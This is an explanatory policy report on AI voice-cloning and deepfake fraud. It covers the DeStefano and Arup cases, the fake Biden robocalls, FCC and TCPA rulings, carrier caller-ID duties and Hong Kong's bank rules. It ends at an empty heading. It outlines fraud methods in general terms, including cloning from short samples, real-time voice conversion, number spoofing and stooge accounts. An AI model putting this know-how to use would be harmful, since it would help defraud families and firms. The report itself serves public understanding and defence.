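# Policy responses to AI voice-cloning and deepfake fraud since 2023

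## How copied voices and faces are used to steal

In AI voice-cloning and deepfake fraud, a criminal uses software to sound or look like someone the victim trusts, then asks for money. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, usually produced from a short recording. Deepfake is the wider term for AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass as a real person. Before voice cloning, callers had posed as relatives in trouble for years, and fake kidnappers had played generic recordings of screams, as Karimi reported for CNN in *‘Mom, these bad men have me’* (2023). Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Karimi that cloning a voice could now cost as little as $5 a month.

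Governments have since responded with rulings, statutes, duties on banks, labelling rules and prosecutions. The question is whether these measures changed what the companies behind the tools must do and what the tools can do, or only punished and contained misuse.

### From a short sample to new speech

Developers train a speech model on recordings of many speakers. This training enables the model to turn text into natural-sounding speech and to represent the differences between voices, including pitch, timbre, accent and pace. As a result, the software needs only a short sample of the target's voice. It reduces the sample to a set of numbers describing the voice, then uses them to generate speech in a matching voice from any text the user types, even if the target never said those words.

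In 2023 Farid thought that under a minute of audio was enough for a reasonably good voice clone, and noted that some people claimed a few seconds would do. The figure now commonly cited is three seconds. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, traces it to tests by McAfee in which a clip of that length yielded an 85% match to the speaker. McAfee sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in a short figure, and a match score does not measure whether a parent would be fooled. The difference hardly matters for most people with a public social media account, since they have posted far more than a minute of audio.

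Fraudsters can type a script, have software read it in a cloned voice, and play the recordings during a call, but they can't use them to answer questions they didn't expect. Real-time conversion instead changes the fraudster's voice as they speak. It keeps their words and timing, and the delay is short enough for conversation. Similar software can put another person's face over the fraudster's during a video call. Fraudsters using these tools can respond to questions, but they still don't know what the real person knows, so the FBI advises families to agree on a password.

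### The main frauds

In the best-known version of the scam, the caller imitates a relative in distress. On 20 January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, of Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she thought was her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, sobbing that she had messed up. Brianna was away training for a ski race. A man came on the line, said he had Brianna and demanded $1 million, which he later cut to $50,000 in cash. Another mother called 911, and the dispatcher recognised the hoax at once. DeStefano did not believe it was a hoax until somebody handed her a phone with Brianna on the other end. She lost no money, and in June 2023 she testified about the call to a US Senate subcommittee.

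In 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, took a call from a number that looked like her daughter's and heard a young woman crying, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). The callers wanted bond money. Brightwell withdrew $15,000 and gave it to a "legal courier" who came to the house, as she told FOX 13 News in *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, and only afterwards reached her real daughter. The callers may have faked the number. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Mayes Warns of the Danger of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Clone Scams*, warned that fraudsters may combine a cloned voice with spoofing, which means faking the number that appears on the recipient's screen.

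Criminals can use fake pictures the same way they use cloned voices. The FBI's chief in Phoenix said in February 2026 that investigators can no longer trust a video as proof that a kidnapped person is alive, as Fortune (2026) reported during the search for a missing Arizona woman.

At work, the trusted person is usually a superior. In what the FBI calls business email compromise, criminals pose as a chief executive or a supplier and direct an employee to wire funds. An employee who doubts an email may try to speak to the sender, but a cloned voice or face defeats that check, as it did in the 2024 video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million. In February 2026, fraudsters cloned the managing partner of a law firm, which led a private bank to transfer $108 million (Cole 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*).

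Cole writes mainly about scammers who pose as officials. Police in Florida reported in October 2026 that scammers had cloned a named officer's voice, left a resident a voicemail and used the officer's picture. Such callers typically claim that the victim has missed jury duty or faces an arrest warrant. Residents of Georgia and Pennsylvania had reported similar calls that month, but those reports do not explicitly mention cloning, only that the callers sometimes sounded like local officers.

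The celebrity investment advertisement works differently, because the victim has no personal tie to the copied person. Criminals make video of a celebrity, a chief executive or some other trusted figure endorsing an investment, place it on social media, and draw those who respond into a supposed investment club. One clip can serve any number of viewers. The channel is growing too: reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law.)

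### From developer to fraudster

These frauds follow much the same route from a trained model to stolen money. A developer trains the model. A cloning service, which may also be the developer, lets customers copy voices through a website, app or programming interface. The copied voice reaches the victim over a delivery channel, such as a telephone network, a messaging app or a social media platform. The victim's money then reaches the fraudster through a payment channel, which may be a bank, a payment app, a cryptocurrency exchange or an envelope of cash. Lawmakers can regulate any of these parties, but only the developer and the cloning service supply the tool.

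Fraudsters are often the hardest people to punish because many operate from abroad. In 2023 an FBI spokesperson told Karimi that most virtual-kidnapping calls to Americans came from Mexico. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The FBI counts 13 joint operations with Indian police forces in 2025, which led to about 175 arrests over call-centre fraud, but there were more than 80,000 complaints about that kind of fraud in the same year.

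Telephone companies and banks, by contrast, have licences and addresses, but scammers have many ways to reach people. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found that 17% of scams in their households began with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call, 12% with a social media post and 10% with a text message. Half involved two or more means of communication. A rule about telephone calls therefore leaves most of these routes open, even if it works perfectly.

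Payment channels are fewer, and the money has to pass through one of them. In nearly half of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim personally sent the money. This is authorised payment fraud, in which a deceived customer gives the bank a genuine instruction. Payment apps were the most common route, at 42% of those cases. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* describes FTC data in which bank payments rank first by value and cryptocurrency second. Recovery depends a good deal on speed. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze stolen funds in only 3,900 incidents, but it saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. Two-thirds of victims in Gallup's survey recovered nothing. Brightwell's $15,000 left her bank as an ordinary withdrawal, so no payment system could recall it.

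A rule that binds suppliers of voice-cloning tools would apply at the earliest stage, before anyone has placed a call. But it is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A fraudster with such a model doesn't need a cloning service, so no company can check whose voice is being cloned.

### How much money, and how much of it involves AI

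The most cited figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. For 2025 it recorded $893 million in losses from 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related", out of about $20.9 billion from just over a million complaints of all kinds. That is roughly 4% of the money and 2% of the complaints. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses. The categories closest to the frauds described above look like this:

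| FBI category, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses in category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Confidence and romance (includes relatives in distress) | 626 | $19 million | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | $798 million |

Investment fraud dominates. The relative in distress, the fraud that brought DeStefano to the Senate, barely registers: the FBI puts losses to distress scams at just over $5 million. The business figure is small as well, and fragile, since the $108 million transfer of February 2026 was by itself more than three times the FBI's total for the whole of 2025. (The full breakdown by crime type adds up to only about $799 million and 13,500 complaints, so any shares worked out from it are approximate.)

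The label means that the information in the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has established that a criminal used AI. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply such labels, but they work from what the complainant wrote. The FBI did not capture the label in 2023 or 2024, so its comparison of complaints from older people has no AI figures for those years to compare with the 2025 number.

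The figure probably overstates losses from cloned voices and faces. It covers every use of AI, including chatbots that write a fake suitor's messages or a fake executive's emails, and it counts the whole of each loss, however small a part AI played. It may also include frauds where AI was only a selling point. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to the Senate for the Consumer Federation of America, describes investment schemes whose promoters claim that an AI will trade cryptocurrency at a profit. Victims of these schemes would naturally mention AI when complaining, even if the fraudster had used none. Since investment fraud makes up most of the total, such cases could inflate it a lot, though the FBI does not count them separately.

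There are equally solid reasons to think it too low. Victims who never suspect AI do not mention it, and many victims do not complain at all. In Gallup's survey, only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The FBI also argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in investment losses overall shows that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That inference is weak, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud did not use AI.

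Estimates of total scam losses, including unreported ones, vary widely. Gallup estimates $68 billion for 2025, in a study whose funders include banks, AT&T and Meta. Winters's testimony puts the true cost at 7 to 25 times the reported $21 billion, but also gives an upper estimate of $148 billion, which is about 7 times the reported amount. None of these figures measures how much AI contributed. Gallup's respondents said that 12% of the scams included AI or a deepfake, a far larger share than in the FBI's complaints. That share, too, depends on what victims believe, and Gallup notes that AI may be hard for them to detect.

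People reported about $16 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2025, including $3.5 billion lost to impostors, but the agency gives no separate figure for losses involving AI (FTC, 2026). Adding these losses to the FBI's total could count some of them twice, because a victim can complain to both agencies. Many impersonation scams do not need a copied voice. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025, and the FTC (2026) attributes the rise partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

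The victim of a phone call cannot reliably tell whether the voice was a clone. Calls like DeStefano's last a few minutes, an ordinary phone line removes some of the detail in a voice, and few people record the call. The listener is also frightened and primed to recognise one particular person. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know, so a sobbing accomplice might be enough to fool them. In DeStefano's case, the man refused to let her talk to her daughter, which is consistent with a prepared clip of a cloned voice, but also with an accomplice or a stock recording.

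When Karimi wrote about that call, the police had not verified that AI was involved. Farid said that, as far as he knew, the software of the time could not reproduce a terrified child, though he would not rule it out. The FBI had noticed no rise in virtual kidnappings. Two months later, the witness list for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) described DeStefano as the victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping", and Courthouse News reported the clone as a fact. WFLA also stated as fact, in its headline, that AI cloned the voice of Brightwell's daughter, while FOX 13 News reported this as Brightwell's belief. Both women may well be right. Farid's doubt about the technology is certainly dated, and a deepfake researcher whom Arshad quotes now places voice cloning past the "indistinguishable threshold", but better clones also make it harder for the person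 on the phone to tell whether a voice is cloned.

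## The US ruling on AI voices in robocalls

On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, announced that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) covers calls made with AI-generated voices, which fraudsters can use to pose as a relative in distress. Congress passed the Act in 1991, largely to protect people from telemarketers. It governs robocalls, meaning calls that an autodialler places or that play an artificial or prerecorded voice.

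### What the FCC decided

The TCPA prohibits calling a home line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person called has agreed in advance or an exemption applies. A parallel clause protects mobile phones and emergency lines. Congress defined neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded voice", so a company whose software talked like a person could argue that the Act did not cover its calls.

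The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) settled that existing restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices in robocalls cover AI-cloned voices. It is a declaratory ruling, so it interprets existing law and makes no new law. Under the ruling, a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and software that plays recorded speech is using a prerecorded voice.

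In 2024 the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers calls in which conversational AI stands in for a live agent. It applied the logic of its 2020 decision on soundboards, systems that let a human operator reply to the person called by choosing recorded clips. That decision found that the operator's presence did not exempt a call from the Act. The FCC also cited *Trim v. Reward Zone*, a 2023 appeals court decision that described an artificial voice as including human-sounding speech from an AI, although that case was about text messages. Twenty-six state attorneys general had urged the FCC's reading, and no commenter opposed it.

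A caller may use an AI voice if the recipient has given prior express consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call, and an advertisement must also offer a way to stop further calls. Emergency calls need no consent. A caller who breaks the consent rule owes the recipient $500 for each call, and a court can triple that if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully. Recipients and state attorneys general can sue, and the FCC can impose fines.

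The FCC's ruling still allows AI voices in robocalls to people who have agreed to such calls, such as a pharmacy's prescription reminders to its customers. Many people nevertheless believed that the FCC had made AI voices illegal, partly because of the agency's own publicity. A week before the ruling, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had proposed to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal", according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's summary. On the day of the ruling, both Rosenworcel and her fellow commissioner Gomez (2024) mentioned the exception for consent. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2024), pointed out that, contrary to media reports, the ruling did not ban the use of AI.

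Under the TCPA, the caller needs consent from the person receiving the call, but not from the person whose voice was cloned. The ruling applies only to telephone calls, so it does not restrict making voice clones or selling the software that makes them.

### The fake Biden calls

The FCC had been asking for views on AI and robocalls since November 2023. It then moved quickly, partly because of what happened in New Hampshire on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. That evening thousands of voters answered the phone to what sounded like President Biden. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", told Democrats to save their vote for November, and warned that voting on Tuesday would help Donald Trump. (Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.)

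Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which draws on emails, text messages and an interview with him, Kramer emailed a script on the morning of 20 January to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician used software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, and sent back two versions of the message. The timestamps on the emails are an hour and a quarter apart. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Pindrop, an audio analysis company, separately traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software.

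Kramer sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, which sells automated calling. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under common ownership, and Life passed calls to carriers, including Lingo Telecom, that could put them on the public telephone network. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m., and by 7:12 p.m. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581.

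Kramer also made the calls appear to come from the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot, as Fortune (2024) reported. He found her number in campaign filings. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to pick up, and he expected Sullivan to make a fuss. She was out to dinner when strangers began calling her back, and she spent the rest of that evening and all of the next day trying to correct the message.

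Investigators traced the calls even though Kramer had assured the magician that the fake number made this impossible. Each company that handles a call records who passed it on, and the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of telephone companies that the FCC has registered for this work, can follow those records backwards. They led to Lingo, which named Life, which named Voice Broadcasting and its client. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying such traffic. It also made a threat much more serious for a telephone company than a fine, telling all other US carriers that they could refuse every call from Lingo unless Lingo dealt with the problem within 48 hours.

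The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Kramer compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws, and claimed that regulators would not have acted without him.

The TCPA already covered his message because it was prerecorded, whatever had produced the voice. In 2023 the FCC had fined two political operatives, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, more than $5 million under the same Act over robocalls meant to discourage voting in 2020. The ruling makes more difference for software that composes its replies during the call, because there may be no recording and the caller might otherwise have argued that the software was equivalent to a live agent.

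### Who was punished

The calls needed a script, a voice, a calling company and a carrier. The consequences fell unevenly on the people and companies that supplied them:

| Party | Part in the calls | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the number, ordered the calls | $6 million FCC fine; acquittal on all criminal charges; $22,500 in damages and a permanent injunction |
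| The magician | Made the recording | No FCC fine; not a defendant in the civil suit |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the cloning software | No FCC fine; not a defendant in the civil suit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | No FCC fine; settlement of the civil suit, with a compliance plan |
| Lingo Telecom | Put 3,978 of the calls on the public network | $1 million FCC penalty, with a compliance plan; settlement of the civil suit |

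The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not under its ruling on AI voices. The Act forbids sending false caller ID in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC verified a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately and done serious harm. What a caller says does not affect whether the caller has broken that law, so Kramer would have faced the same base fine if he had hired a human impressionist, although the FCC cited his misuse of AI as one reason for the increase.

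The FCC may never collect Kramer's fine. He acknowledged the proposed fine by email but did not contest or pay it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in a case about AT&T that the FCC's fines are not binding in themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. Anyone who refuses to pay owes nothing, and the fine gathers no interest, until the Justice Department sues and wins. The defendant has the right to a jury trial that considers the facts afresh. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is September 2029.

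New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. Kramer admitted orchestrating the message (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press, 2025). A Belknap County jury nevertheless acquitted him on every charge in June 2025 (*Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

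The civil suit raised further questions about the TCPA. The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters brought it in March 2024 against Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire to dismiss the claims against them. They argued, among other things, that FCC rules allow recorded political calls to landlines without consent, and that the three voters had received the message on landlines. The court did not decide whether the calls qualified for this exemption, so the consent requirement at the centre of the FCC's ruling may not have applied to some of the calls that prompted it. But even exempt calls must include an automated way to opt out. This message instead told people to ring Sullivan, in a sentence that Voice Broadcasting had added with Kramer's permission.

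The court's decision also helps explain why the TCPA is a poor tool against a cloning service. The Act binds whoever initiates a call, which can be the company that physically places it or someone so closely involved in that particular call that the law treats them as having placed it. A person can also be liable for calls that agents make on their behalf, which is how the Act applied to Kramer. A calling platform risks liability if it knowingly lets customers make unlawful calls. But the FCC has interpreted the Act as generally excluding people who merely have some role in the chain of events behind a call. ElevenLabs' software made the recording, but the company had no part in placing the calls.

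Lingo settled in March 2025, and Voice Broadcasting and Life followed in May. According to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*, the latter two acknowledged that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters" and agreed to adopt measures against such messages.

Kramer never appeared in court, so the court treated the factual claims against him as true. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters, and McAuliffe (2025) approved it in an *Order* of 20 November. Each award consisted of $1,500 under the TCPA and $6,000 under two state laws on political calls. The court held that the three were victims of attempted intimidation, even though none had believed the message and all had voted. The judgment is a weak precedent because Kramer did not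 argue his side, although the League of Women Voters described it as a landmark.

### What telephone carriers must check

Lingo's offence was vouching for a phone number that its customer's client had no right to use. Since June 2021 the FCC has required carriers, with some exceptions, to authenticate caller ID on internet-based telephone networks through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier where a call begins attaches a digitally signed statement of what it knows about the caller. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the statement to help decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

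The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains that the statement includes a grade. A carrier gives an A if it can identify its customer and has verified the customer's connection with the displayed number. It gives a B if it can identify the customer but has not verified that connection. It gives a C if it has no relationship with the caller, as often happens with calls from foreign networks.

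Lingo gave all 3,978 calls it carried an A-level attestation, the highest caller ID rating. Life had certified that it would identify its customers and verify their numbers, and Lingo also had its own past research on Life and 16 years of Life's calling patterns. In the settlement attached to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo admitted that it had not independently checked whether Life's customers were entitled to use the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024. Lingo responded that it had followed all the rules and had no part in producing the calls, but in August it agreed to pay $1 million.

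Under terms that bind only Lingo, the company must now obtain independent records to confirm who its customers are and what business they are in. It can give an A grade only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself supplied to the caller, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). This restriction would have prevented the A grades on Kramer's calls, since Lingo had not issued Sullivan's number to Life.

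Caller ID authentication could help with calls like the one to Sharon Brightwell, which seemed to come from her daughter's number, but it doesn't detect cloned voices. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can get an A-level attestation and then use a cloned voice on the call. Calls made through messaging apps don't pass through the system.

The FCC thinks carriers still let in too many bad customers. In April, Chairman Brendan Carr complained that some originating carriers do too little vetting, and the agency proposed new measures for them to take before a call begins (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). In July it proposed improvements to call authentication and to its Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers certify what they are doing to stop illegal calls. Days earlier, officials had met telephone and social media companies to discuss payment fraud (Carr,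 2026, another *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). An earlier proposal would discourage the use of US area codes on calls from overseas and help people recognise foreign calls (FCC, 2025).

A proposal does not bind carriers. US subscribers receive more than 2.5 billion robocalls a month, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers*.

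### What has changed since the ruling

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, a proposal published in September 2024, would go further than the agency's ruling. It would define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose when they are using AI and to mention AI when they ask for consent. Under the present rules, a person can agree to artificial or recorded calls without knowing that the voice may come from an AI. There is no public sign that the FCC has adopted or withdrawn the proposal.

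The FCC's 2024 ruling now carries less authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over faxed advertisements under the TCPA. The Court held, in a passage Mondaq quotes, that district courts in enforcement cases must interpret the statute themselves and are not bound by the agency's reading. Many courts had previously treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. A defendant sued over an AI voice call can now ask the judge not to follow the 2024 ruling.

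If a call used speech that software generated from text, the defendant would probably lose anyway. It is hard to think of an ordinary meaning of "artificial voice" that excludes a voice with no speaker, and the appeal court in *Trim* had described the term in much the same way before the FCC did. The decision matters more where the Act's wording is less clear. The National Consumer Law Center notes that callers who have relied on FCC interpretations in their defence also face the same uncertainty.

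Congress could settle the question by amending the Act. The QUIET Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would require robocallers who use AI to imitate a human to say so at the start of the call or text. It would also double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. When the FCC issued its ruling, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks welcomed a similar increase in a broader robocall bill.

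The disclosure rule would mainly affect businesses that already try to comply, since admitting that a voice is fake would defeat a fraudster's purpose. Raising the maximum penalty would not obviously help either, because the FCC fined Kramer $2,000 per call when it could have fined him up to $14,067. The harder problem is finding callers and collecting the fines.

### Three calls under the present law

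The TCPA works best against a recorded message sent to thousands of people. If criminals cloned a celebrity's voice to promote an investment and sent the recording to 10,000 phones without consent, they would owe the recipients $5 million, or up to $15 million if a court found that they had acted knowingly. A campaign of that size also usually needs a calling company and a carrier, and investigators can use their records to find the customer, as they did in New Hampshire.

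It is less clear whether the ruling covers a fraudster abroad who talks to the victim live through software that converts one voice into another. The TCPA applies to callers outside the United States if the recipient is inside, but the converted voice may not count as artificial. The FCC's main reason for calling clones artificial was that no person is speaking the words, but here a person speaks every word and the software changes how they sound.

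Other parts of the ruling favour the victim. The FCC included technology that uses an audio clip to make it seem that a real person is on the line, which describes voice conversion fairly well. Under the soundboard decision, a caller can be liable even when a human controls the call, although the operators in that case were playing recordings. A court could reasonably conclude that what matters is the voice the victim hears, but after *McLaughlin* it would have to reach that conclusion from the Act itself. Winning might still be worth very little, since the victim would have to find the fraudster and enforce the judgment in another country.

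The Act clearly applies when a fraudster plays a clone of a child's voice to one family. It covers "any telephone call" of the prohibited kind, with no minimum number, and the FCC mentioned faked relatives when it explained why cloning was harmful. The parent has not consented, so the call is unlawful. But someone already committing extortion or fraud is unlikely to be deterred by a further $500, or even $1,500.

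The FCC argued that the consent rule would at least make people cautious about such calls. That seems optimistic, because a parent who thinks her daughter is sobbing on the line has no reason to suspect a robocall. If she later sued, she would have to identify the caller and show that the voice was synthetic or recorded. The TCPA's rule on artificial voices would not apply if the voice was an accomplice crying live into the phone.

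The FCC does not appear to publish a count of penalties for voice-cloning fraud. The nearest figure is from the law firm Perkins Coie, which counted the New Hampshire case as the agency's third enforcement action against political robocalls since the previous presidential election. The other two were the fine on Burkman and Wohl and a $10 million fine on Kenneth Moser in 2020.

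## The Hong Kong video-call theft and the duties put on banks

Rules for telephone carriers do not cover video meetings. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, joined a video meeting in which every other participant was a deepfake, and then sent the criminals HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The money passed through ordinary bank accounts. Banks in several countries must now spot such payments or refund the victims, and some governments have added duties for platforms that carry scam advertisements. Most of these rules protect individuals and very small businesses, so they would have done little for Arup.

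### The theft from Arup

In mid-January the employee, who worked in the finance department, received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the UK and called for a secret transaction (SCMP, *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*). He had doubts, but he joined a video meeting and was reassured to see several people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew (Dezeen, *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*). The police later said that everyone else on the call was fake (Kong, *Everyone looked real*).

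The police concluded that the meeting was prerecorded and involved no interaction with the employee, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024. They believed that the criminals had downloaded public video clips and voice recordings of the chief financial officer and used them to generate the meeting. The fake officer gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the criminals then sent further payment instructions by instant message.

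The victim recalled that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting telling him where to send money and then left in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The criminals also told other employees to attend, and contacted staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. A recording was enough to deceive the victim because a subordinate taking orders from a senior executive has little reason to interrupt.

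Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he discovered the fraud only after the transfers, when he checked with the UK head office. The whole HK$200 million was gone by the time the police heard about it on 29 January, according to the news site HKFP.

Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering", because the criminals had not broken into any of the firm's systems. Greig then spent about 45 minutes trying to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, and did not find the result very convincing (World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025)).

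There is no public record of any arrest or recovered money in the Arup case. The police had arrested nobody by May 2024 and were still investigating in June. In December 2024 the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, another written reply, counted three deepfake frauds so far that year and mentioned arrests in only one. In that case, a triad-run syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments. The police arrested 27 people, and the case involved more than HK$360 million.

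Investigators have done better elsewhere. US prosecutors have charged three people over a $129 million deepfake scheme (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). Police sometimes recover money too. Singapore and Hong Kong police recovered over S$670,000 from a scam that also involved digital impersonation (Singapore Police Force, 2025, *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam*), but that is about 2% of what Arup lost.

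### What Hong Kong did next

The police publicity has the clearest official link to the theft. The police told reporters in February 2024 that they were highlighting the case because it was the first of its kind in the city and the sum was large. They advised people to ask a caller to turn their head, test the caller with questions, phone to confirm any request for money, and avoid video calls from strangers.

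Some of this advice will become outdated. Asking someone to turn their head exposes a recording because it cannot respond, but live face-swapping software can follow the movement. Calling the real person on a known number works against both. The warnings also did not reach everyone. In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company sent nearly HK$4 million to a local account after a video meeting of almost 30 minutes with another fake chief financial officer from a UK head office.

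Hong Kong's main tool for screening accounts was already running when the criminals contacted Arup. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, had launched its Suspicious Account Alert with the police and the banks in November 2023. The alert checks a payment's recipient against Scameter, a police database of suspected scam accounts, phone numbers and websites. If Scameter marks the recipient as high risk, the customer sees a warning before confirming the payment.

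At first the alert covered only payments made through the city's instant payment system to a phone number or other substitute for an account number. In August 2024, 32 banks and 10 operators of stored-value accounts extended it to internet banking and branches (HKMA, 2024). HKMA's *Expansion of Suspicious Account Alert for Automated Teller Machine transactions* (2024) describes its extension to cash machines that December. A transfer to an ordinary account number, which is how a company would usually pay, would therefore have produced no warning in January 2024. Today it would produce one only if the police database already listed the account, and a criminal can avoid that by using a new account.

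Banks have also been able to share information about suspicious corporate accounts since June 2023, before the theft, through a platform called FINEST. A law that took effect in November 2025 extended this voluntary sharing to individuals' accounts. Only 10 banks were using the platform in October 2025, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of that month. A year later, all 28 retail banks had joined and the shared data covered more than 95% of bank accounts, according to Now Finance's *金管局聯同銀行業界等四層面打擊騙案*.

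The sharing matters because thieves need bank accounts to receive the money. Arup's money went to five accounts, an average of HK$40 million each. People who lend or sell such accounts, whom the police call stooges, are much easier to catch than the organisers. In the first eight months of 2025 the police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, about 70% of them stooge account holders. Since the end of 2023, courts have lengthened the sentences of 169 account holders to between 21 and 75 months.

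The most direct duty on banks came in December 2024. HKMA's *Measures to protect bank customers from authorized payment scams* (2024), a circular to all retail banks, told them to have the following in place by 30 June 2025:

- a monitoring system that looks for signs of a scam in the customer's risk profile, usual behaviour and transactions, and in outside intelligence about accounts
- staff who question the customer about the purpose of a risky payment and their relationship with the recipient, and judge whether the answers fit what the bank knows
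- a way to escalate, by seeking help from the police if the customer insists or is unreachable, and by considering a temporary hold if a scam is highly likely.

Fifteen payments totalling HK$200 million in a week, all to the same five accounts, might well have triggered such a system, although a large engineering firm regularly makes big payments. Uncovering the fraud by questioning the employee would have been harder, because he believed he was working on a secret transaction for his chief financial officer and so had a reason to give the bank a bland answer. A bank that insisted on speaking to a second person at Arup would have had a better chance of uncovering it, but the circular does not require this.

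The HKMA justified the circular by citing the general rise in fraud, from about 8,000 cases in 2018 to nearly 40,000 in 2023, and the number of complaints about authorised payments. The circular does not mention the Arup theft, though it may have influenced officials.

In August 2025, the HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) made deepfakes an explicit part of bank guidance by adding "deepfake detection" to three existing security measures. It focuses on a different fraud, in which a criminal uses a fake face to pass a bank's own identity check. The HKMA (2025) recommends in an annex that banks protect the customer's phone camera against injected video, ask for random movements during the check, and analyse the image for signs of forgery. The HKMA found that banks using such tools had improved their detection of sophisticated live deepfakes by more than 95% "in number", but did not say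 how many attacks there were or how many the banks had missed.

Those checks could make a theft like Arup's harder by stopping criminals from using false faces to open accounts to receive the money. They would not stop a stooge who opens an account with a real face, and none of them covers a meeting between a company's employee and a fake executive.

Business customers also get less protection than individuals. In April 2025 the HKMA issued a package of online banking measures for individual customers, but only encouraged banks to consider extending them to businesses (HKMA, 2025).

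### Hong Kong's position on a deepfake law

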